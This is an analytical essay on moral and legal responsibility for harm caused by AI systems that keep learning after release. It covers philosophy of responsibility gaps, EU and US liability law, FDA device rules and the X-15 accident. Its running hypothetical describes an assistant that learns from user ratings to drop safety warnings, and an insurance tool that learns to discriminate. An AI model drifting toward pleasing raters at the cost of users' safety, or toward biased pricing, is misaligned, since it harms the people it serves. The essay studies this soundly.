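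Another possibility is to blame the users who taught the assistant. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes a responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to tell how much each is to blame. Its example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too. All these people had failed in some duty, but the assistant's thousands of users did nothing wrong by preferring shorter answers, so none of them deserves even a small share of the blame.

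### Blame for releasing an unpredictable system

The developer did choose to release a system whose behaviour it could not fully predict. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer couldn't control the vehicle once it had left, but is clearly to blame for not taking care beforehand. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where everyone involved took reasonable care and meant no harm, and challenges those who believe in such gaps to specify when that happens.

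Some philosophers make the stronger claim that anyone who uses a machine knowing it might go wrong is responsible if it does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that a careful traveller who knows that planes can crash is not responsible for dying in one. The comparison is imperfect because a developer, unlike the traveller, endangers other people. But the objection still seems right. Almost every useful product carries some risk, so knowing about the risk is not enough for blame.

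How much care is reasonable depends partly on what people know at the time. In 2004 a developer might not have expected ratings to gradually weaken safety warnings. A developer in December 2026 can learn from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and from many experiments. The household assistant's developer is to blame if it ran no safety tests after release.

Now suppose that the developer compared every update with the original version, released each one in stages and investigated complaints. The assistant kept giving warnings to most people but dropped them for users who wrote like electricians, which no test had covered. The injured customer happened to write like one. There may be a real gap in responsibility here, although a critic could say that the developer should have tested for this, since Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot also learned to treat a small group of users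 differently.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) answer that it is still unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. Participants in NIST's workshops also complained of a lack of standards for monitoring. Without such standards, even a careless developer can plausibly claim to have done enough.

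### Whether the remaining gap matters

On the view Tigard (2020) defends in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, there is no responsibility gap even if the careful developer is blameless. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

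This may be correct, but it offers little to the injured customer, who can still reasonably ask what went wrong and whether it will happen again. In a later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard describes holding one another responsible as partly an attempt to understand other people and improve the future. On that view, the customer can demand an explanation and better tests from the developer, whether or not the developer deserves blame. *Find the Gap* agrees that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, and points out that people routinely hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control. But it objects that Tigard doesn't make clear what justifies these practices, and argues that they are justified because they help people become more responsible. That is a good reason to criticise even a careful developer, but not to punish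 one.

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people are still blameworthy, so they still have an incentive to take care. Königs also rejects Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, arguing that a weapon can spare civilians whether or not anyone would answer for their deaths, and that an army can show respect for its enemies in other ways, above all by trying not to kill civilians.

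In the household case, the reply about incentives works only if somebody can tell a careful developer from a careless one. This is harder when the system keeps learning, because the version that caused the injury may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. If the developer kept no record of the system's updates, nobody may be able to establish when the warnings disappeared or who could have noticed.

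Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator faces a tragic choice, in which every option wrongs someone. Whoever decides may suffer guilt and unfair blame. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but people gain from this only if they don't look for someone else to hold responsible.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. The household assistant's lapse was not a tragic choice, since there was no serious moral reason against giving a one-line warning. Learning after release also weakens the argument even in the cases it is meant to cover. If a hospital approves a program for allocating ventilators and the program then changes how it weighs patients, the hospital's reasons for trusting it may no longer hold. Danaher acknowledges that companies could misuse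 the argument to hide their part in a harm. Facebook, for example, denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising on its platform by citing the complexity of its algorithm.

### Four gaps, and which of them learning causes

Matthias, Sparrow and Königs are mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing for different reasons.

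| Gap | What is missing | Example with the household assistant | Effect of learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could have foreseen that the warnings would disappear | Can cause the gap |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Shop staff can't explain the advice they passed on | Makes it worse |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to citizens | A council uses the assistant to advise its tenants and can't account for the advice | Makes it worse |
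| Active responsibility | People who recognise and act on a duty to prevent harm | Engineers watch the ratings and assume that safety is somebody else's job | Does not cause it |

Culpability gaps existed before AI, since large bureaucracies also cause harm that no individual could have prevented. But learning after deployment creates new gaps, because it changes a system after its last check.

The two accountability gaps would exist even if the assistant did not keep learning, since nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why it produced a given output. Companies also keep their methods secret. In public services, software engineers and data analysts, often at private firms, now make decisions that officials used to make. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some American states used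 to allocate welfare benefits. Continued learning makes such errors even harder to explain, because an accurate explanation may become wrong as the system changes.

People fail to take active responsibility because of their training, their employers' priorities and pressure from superiors. If the developer stopped the assistant from learning, its engineers would still be monitoring the wrong metrics. But this neglect is more dangerous when the assistant keeps learning, because the duty to prevent harm then continues after the pre-release tests.

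Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single technical or legal remedy can close all four gaps. They propose designing the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and the people in it can do their part. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would drop the idea of a responsibility gap because they think it distracts from gaps in control.

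### The moral crumple zone

People may be blamed when they don't deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A moral crumple zone is the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator typically had little control over what happened. *Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about the idea, applies it to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

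Suppose the hardware chain pays an adviser to watch the assistant's conversations and step in when its advice looks dangerous. At 300 conversations an hour, the adviser has 12 seconds for each. The records show that the injured customer's conversation appeared on the adviser's screen, and the chain dismisses the adviser for missing it.

Blaming a supervisor in this way is even more unfair when the system keeps learning after release. During the first months the assistant always gave the warning, so the adviser had good reason to stop looking for it. The adviser's trust was based on that earlier version, and nobody had told the adviser about the change. Before blaming a supervisor, an investigator should ask whether they knew how the system had changed and had the time and authority to stop it.

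Sparrow has a similar worry about making commanders answer for weapons they can't control. Danaher cites Elish's work as a warning that rushing to fill a responsibility gap can do more harm than leaving it open.

### Blame and the duty to compensate

The injured customer may have a claim to compensation even if nobody is to blame. Similarly, a guest who trips and breaks a vase may owe the host a new one without having done anything wrong. Königs calls this kind of duty moral liability for damages and distinguishes it from blame. The first premise of the argument is about when blame is fair, and a duty to pay may not require the same knowledge and control. The developer may therefore still have to pay, although the argument seems to rule this out because Matthias discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together.

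There are good reasons to make even a careful developer pay. The developer profits from the assistant's learning, decides how fast it learns and can spread the cost. If the injury costs £500,000 and the assistant has a million subscribers, 50p from each would cover it, while the full sum could ruin the customer. Strict liability is a legal version of this idea, and makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault.

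Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which would compensate victims without making any individual liable. A fund could still pay the customer if the developer had gone bankrupt. But careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless those whose products cause more harm had to contribute more.

Money doesn't give the customer an explanation or an apology. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. The household assistant's developer could promise before release to answer for whatever the assistant learned. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke criticise a similar proposal, that someone in high office accept responsibility in advance, as a form of scapegoating. The criticism is weaker when a company volunteers and controls the updates. Such a promise would give the customer someone to question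 and a stronger claim to an apology, but it would not make a careful developer guilty of carelessness.

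## Who is liable in law for harm from learned behaviour

Whether an injured customer wins compensation depends partly on the kind of claim. In a fault-based claim, the customer has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a strict liability claim over a product, the customer has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful its maker was.

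Fault-based and strict liability differ most when the developer was careful. If the household assistant's developer compared every update with the original version and still missed the problem, a fault-based claim would probably fail, but a strict liability claim might succeed.

### A model that learns to discriminate

The law professor Wilf-Townsend describes a case in which liability is harder to assign than it is for an electric shock. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software firm then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the retrained model, which learns from that use and begins to discriminate illegally against clients, without the agent intending it.

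The developer can reply that its model did not discriminate when the software firm received it, and the firm can say the same about the tool it sold. The agent caused the change but is much less able than the developer to understand the risk or guard against it. Suppose one client in the EU pays €300 a year more for cover because of their race.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces strict liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

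Member states have until 9 December to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. More states may have finished since. Delay can hurt victims, because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that the state has not yet put into national law.

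The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, the version adopted before publication) covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, according to recital 24, one of the numbered opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the directive's rules.

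The insurance client therefore can't use the directive to recover the extra €300. If the discrimination also caused medically recognised depression, the client might claim the cost of treatment, but would have to persuade a court that the pricing tool was unsafe as well as unfair.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for lost money. The bank JPMorgan, for example, makes the customer bear its agent's losses. A contract can't exclude liability for the kinds of damage the directive covers, but liability for purely financial losses depends on the contract and other law.

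### How the directive applies to the electric shock

The household customer's electric shock is a personal injury, so the directive could cover it. Suppose the developer released the assistant in January 2027 and the accident happened in September.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's phone or on the developer's servers, but information does not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The household assistant's developer could argue that the assistant's instructions are also information. The customer would reply that software which generates dangerous instructions is itself defective. The customer's argument seems stronger, because the new directive's recitals expressly include AI systems as software,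 but no court has yet ruled on it under the directive.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that nobody programmed the assistant to drop its warnings, or just by notifying customers that the assistant may change.

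Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but not if software within their control caused it. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms in this exception. Without the exception, the defence would have protected the developer, since the assistant gave every warning in January. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and also when it consents to someone else modifying the product. A developer would normally have control of a system it runs on its own servers, but might not have control of a model that another company has downloaded and retrained.

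The developer could still argue that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, and courts can consider knowledge that became available while the product was under the developer's control. This defence looks weak for the household assistant, because the risks of learning from users' approval are already well known. It might be stronger if the assistant had stopped warning only people who wrote like electricians. Member states can also restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

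Third parties' actions do not reduce what the developer owes, so it would still have to pay the customer in full if trolls had deliberately given the warnings poor ratings. A court could reduce the award if the customer had also been careless. If the hardware shops had sold the assistant under their own name, they would count as manufacturers too, and the customer could claim the whole sum from either the shops or the developer.

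### Proving what the system had learned

The customer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult when only the developer knows how the assistant changed. Once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of updates. The developer may also have to compile the information into a new document that the court can understand.

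If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the customer shows that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and says the customer does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

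The disclosure rule is weaker when a system keeps learning, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that has overwritten the version that caused the injury could say that it has nothing to disclose. The customer could then rely on the presumption for complex cases. If another law required the developer to keep logs and the system could not keep them, the court would presume a defect. For products with no such requirement, a developer that keeps few records may be harder to sue than one that keeps many, which could encourage developers to keep fewer.

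### When learning creates a new product

Under EU law, a product can count as a new one after a "substantial modification", and recital 40 expressly includes changes due to an AI system's continuous learning in that term. Where product safety law defines the term, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

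The household assistant's loss of warnings could meet both conditions, although it happened gradually. The definition refers to the product's original performance, which suggests that a court should compare the September version with the January one rather than with the previous day's. This would prevent a developer from avoiding the rule through hundreds of small changes, but the court would still have to decide on which day the modification occurred.

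A customer's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but a substantial modification starts a new period. Claims over an assistant released in January 2027 would normally expire in January 2037, but could continue until 2040 if learning substantially modified it in 2030. A system released in 2025 might even come under the new directive if learning substantially modifies it in 2027 and it is then treated as a new product, though no court has confirmed this.

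A substantial modification can also make somebody else liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A company that downloads a model, retrains it and sells the result clearly fits this description. It is much less clear whether the description covers a business that only uses a system that learns.

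### Other claims for the insurance client

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have suited the insurance case better. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output.

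The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over whether to bring it back. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act does not give the insurance client a right to compensation.

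The client can still use discrimination law. An EU directive from 2000 bans racial discrimination in services offered to the public, including practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group. If the client presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. The natural defendant is the agent or the insurer, since they dealt with the client. They might recover the money from the software firm, depending on their contract and national law.

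### The AI Act's rules on learning systems

The EU AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Its main rules apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Articles 43 and 72 of the Act are outside the postponed sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they should have little effect before those dates.

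The amendments did not change the wording on learning systems in Articles 15, 25(1) and 43(4). Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the insurance tool overcharges one group, that group's healthiest members may buy cover elsewhere. Those who remain then make more claims on average, and the tool learns from those claims to keep charging the group more.

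Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after every substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count.

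The software firm could therefore specify in advance that its tool will adjust prices within certain limits as new claims arrive. That plan would not include racial discrimination, so a tool that learned to discriminate would probably need a new assessment. But the firm can arrange one only if it notices the change.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role for the modified system. The Act does not make clear whether an insurance agent modifies a learning tool just by using it. If use counts as modification, the agent would have to assess a model that only the software firm understands. It would make more sense to attribute the modification to the firm, because it designed the tool to learn from its users.

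The 2026 amendments partly solve this problem. The original provider must now give the new provider the technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and provide access for testing. If it does not, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer of a general chatbot could use this exception, but it would not fit a tool already sold for pricing health insurance.

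Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. This rule is the most likely to expose the discrimination, provided the agent's data reaches the software firm. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

Checking for racial bias may require data on clients' race, which EU law tightly restricts. Since July 2026, deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, may use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would work and they follow strict safeguards. But this provision does not require deployers to check for bias. The European Union singled out cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

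A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could argue that learning changes a system's weights but not its design. If courts agreed, an insurance tool released in November 2027 could keep learning for years without having to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act also places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and treats the computing power used in training as one sign of capability. Wilf-Townsend points out that this measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities through use.

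### How American courts might decide

In the United States, claims over injuries like the electric shock mostly fall under state law. In a negligence case, the customer has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Product liability is strict in principle, but design claims can come close to negligence claims because, in many states, the customer has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts generally judge the design as it was at the time of sale, when the household assistant still gave every warning.

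The customer's best argument is probably that the way the assistant learned was defective. The developer sold a system that could learn from poor ratings to omit safety warnings. A fixed rule adding a warning to every answer about wiring would have been an inexpensive alternative.

Recent cases have dealt with related questions. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, a 16-year-old's parents allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory was one of the features that encouraged dependence.

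A manufacturer can be liable even when the user made an obvious mistake. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

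Two other rulings are closer to the insurance case. In 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled that a recruitment software supplier could be directly liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers using its software. In 2023, in *Huskey v. State Farm*, a federal judge in Illinois allowed Black homeowners to pursue a claim that an insurer's automated claims processing disadvantaged them, without having to prove that the insurer intended to discriminate. Both were early rulings on whether the case could continue. The first applied employment law and the second housing law, so neither automatically covers a client buying health insurance.

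Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

None of these rulings depended on whether a system had learned from use. No American court appears to have decided whether behaviour learned after a sale can show that the product was defective when sold, or whether the influence of thousands of users breaks the causal link between the developer and the injury. It is also undecided whether a business becomes responsible as a manufacturer when its ordinary use reshapes a model.

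### Who could have prevented the harm

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test of carelessness. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only part of the harm, only that part counts in the comparison.

Suppose 500 agencies each have their own copy of the insurance tool. Each year, each copy has a 2 per cent chance of learning to discriminate, at an average cost to clients of €100,000. The expected harm is €1 million a year. These figures are invented, as are the costs and effects that follow.

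| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Extra bias tests on the general model before release | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Software firm | Monthly automated bias tests on all 500 copies | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| Agencies | A separate auditor for each agency, at €15,000 | €7.5 million | €900,000 |

On these figures, only the software firm would be careless if it did nothing. It knows what the tool is for and can spread the cost of one test over all its customers. The developer's tests come too early, and each agency would pay far more than it could expect to save its clients.

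Even if the firm runs the tests, €200,000 of expected harm remains. Under fault-based liability, the clients would bear it, because the firm would have taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm would pay and could recover the money by charging each agency €400 a year. Strict liability seems fairer, for the same reasons as with the household assistant.

Who is liable depends on who controls the learning. If the developer hosts every agency's copy and only the developer can test or restore it, the developer should bear more of the liability. The household assistant's developer is in that position. If an agency runs its copy on its own computer, the developer and the software firm may both be unable to see what it has learned. Wilf-Townsend warns that learning in use can separate expertise from control in this way, which may make it harder to hold developers liable. But a firm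 that sells a tool that keeps learning, and gives no one a practical way to check it, could have foreseen this problem when it sold the tool.

Users should bear most of the liability when they deliberately train a model to break the law, or keep using it after they learn that it discriminates. When such users are hard to identify or unable to pay, there is a case for also holding the developer liable if it made its safeguards easy to remove.

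Making the software firm responsible also puts clients' privacy at risk. To test 500 copies every month, the firm would need access to models that have learned from clients' medical and financial details.

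## Learning systems in medicine and transport

Liability law deals with injuries after they happen, whereas regulators of medical devices and aircraft try to prevent them by checking and approving a particular version of a product before anyone uses it. If the product later changes itself, nobody has checked the version in use. Regulators in both fields therefore mostly allow learning only between versions. The manufacturer gathers data from use, trains a new version on it and tests that version before release. In the United States, no federal regulator approves driving software in advance, but Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also updates its cars' software through tested releases.

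### Locked and adaptive devices

A locked medical device gives the same output for the same input until its manufacturer releases a new version, while an adaptive device changes during use. The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices for sale, treats the difference as a matter of degree. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a range from primarily locked devices, which change once a year or less, to devices that adapt continuously to new data.

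The FDA distinguishes automatic changes, which software makes by itself, from manual ones, which involve a person's review or decision. Changes can also be global (the same for every device) or local (fitted to one hospital or patient). A monitor that retuned its alarms every night to suit the patients on its ward would be making automatic, local changes.

According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, the main worry about adaptive devices is that they could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. But a locked device can become less accurate as hospitals buy new equipment and treat different patients. If every retraining needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to put off improvements.

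In 2019 the FDA proposed a compromise, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

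The guidance is only a recommendation, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or stop its sale.

### What a plan contains

The first of a plan's three parts describes the changes. The FDA wants this part to list a limited number of specific, testable changes and to state how often each will happen, whether it will be automatic and whether it will reach every device. Suitable changes include better accuracy from more training data, compatibility with new equipment that produces the same kind of input, and better performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered.

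The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against gradual losses in performance, as in an update gate.

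If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This limit on retesting makes it harder for an unsafe version to pass by luck.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect, which can be dangerous even when each change is harmless alone.

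The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and normally within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA gives hypothetical examples of where the limits lie:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms with nearly the same sensitivity | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
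| Skin-lesion reader | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Better settings for one group of patients at certain sites | The same improvement, checked against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube reader | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

In the monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model to improve its sensitivity and finds that it can also predict a crisis, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer needs a new application because it wants to advertise this ability, but the model would have the ability either way. A plan can therefore control what a manufacturer claims and tests more easily than what a model learns from retraining.

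### An image reader and a new scanner

The FDA's hypothetical software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves those that probably show one up the radiologist's queue. It works with specific X-ray machines. Suppose it flags 92 per cent of misplaced tubes on those machines but only 80 per cent on a new model that several hospitals have bought. These figures are invented because the FDA's version uses letters instead of numbers.

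The manufacturer's plan allows retraining for new machines only if the manufacturer shows with 95 per cent confidence that the new version flags at least 89 per cent of misplaced tubes on every machine, old or new. The plan also limits false alarms, because a system could otherwise pass by flagging every image.

The manufacturer collects images from the new machine, has radiologists mark the misplaced tubes, and sets aside the images from some hospitals for testing. It retrains the model on the rest. In the test, the new version flags 376 of 400 misplaced tubes, or 94 per cent. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

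0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) = 0.94 ± 0.023

The lower end is 91.7 per cent, so the reader passes the test on the new machine. If the manufacturer had tested only 50 misplaced tubes and the reader had flagged 47, the average would still be 94 per cent, but the lower end would be 87.4 per cent and the reader would fail.

Next, the manufacturer tests the same version on the old machines, where it flags only 88 per cent of 1,000 misplaced tubes. The version fails because of catastrophic forgetting, even though it works well on the machine it was retrained for. Adding more of the old images to the training data might fix this, but if the plan specified a different mix, the manufacturer would probably have to go back to the FDA.

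Once a version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling to include the new machine and tells users what has changed. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, but only "if applicable".

An image reader like this gets fairly good feedback. Radiologists eventually read every image, whether or not the software flags it, so they can find the tubes it missed. Good feedback is harder to get for a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate, because treatment changes the outcomes in its records.

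### How many devices have plans

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, of which 977 dated from 2023 or later. About three quarters were in radiology. No published total appears to exist for devices with change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 2024 authorisations and found plans documented in only a minority.

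No authorised device appears to learn continuously in use. The FDA is willing to consider plans that include automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit these updates. But in all six of its examples, the manufacturer develops and tests the new version before releasing it. Public information about authorised devices is patchy, so one that learns continuously could exist without being widely known.

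Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such comparisons could let gradual changes spread from one product to the next. If the older device has a change control plan, the law therefore requires the new product to be compared with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

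### The X-15 accident

In the 1960s, aviation engineers experimented with controls that adjusted themselves in flight. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached a top speed of 6.7 times the speed of sound and an altitude of about 350,000 feet. The third aircraft, X-15-3, was the only one with a "self-adaptive" flight control system, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA analysis.

A flight controller moves an aircraft's control surfaces to correct errors in the aircraft's position. Its gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain would make the controller overcorrect in thick air. A self-adaptive controller changes the gain as conditions change.

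In a simplified model, let k be the gain and a the effect of the control surfaces, which increases with air density. After each correction,

error(new) = (1 − ka) × error

If ka is 0.5, each correction halves the error. Suppose the aircraft then descends into air five times as dense and the gain stays the same. Now ka is 2.5, and each correction multiplies the error by −1.5. An error of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4 degrees, so the nose swings up and down, further each time. An adaptive controller can prevent this only if it reduces the gain quickly enough.

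On 15 November 1967, the rocket plane X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical fault in an experiment on board, which affected the guidance and control systems. According to The Aviationist's *That time an X-15 rocket plane entered hypersonic spin at Mach 5* (2017), the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate as it fell into thicker air. The pitching grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the only fatal accident in the programme's 199 flights.

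*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the accident as the only loss of crew in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The controller, which had worked on earlier flights, contributed to the accident but did not start it. It tuned a few settings and did not learn new behaviour, so the case is weak evidence about how a modern neural network would behave.

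The accident shows how little time there may be to stop a system that adapts in flight. Nobody could have tested the controller's adjustments before they took effect, and earlier successful flights had not shown how it would behave in a fall like this one. Even so, NASA later chose an adaptive control system for its Space Launch System rocket, drawing on ideas from the X-15.

### Aviation rules on learning

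The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which does not change in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". Learned AI is easier to approve because its test results stay valid.

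The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* places responsibility for meeting safety requirements on the designer and developer, not on the AI. In a September presentation, the FAA (2024) listed its principles, which include introducing AI gradually, using existing rules as far as possible and not personifying AI. Engineers traditionally justify aircraft software by showing how its design meets each requirement, but a trained model's behaviour comes from data. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems.

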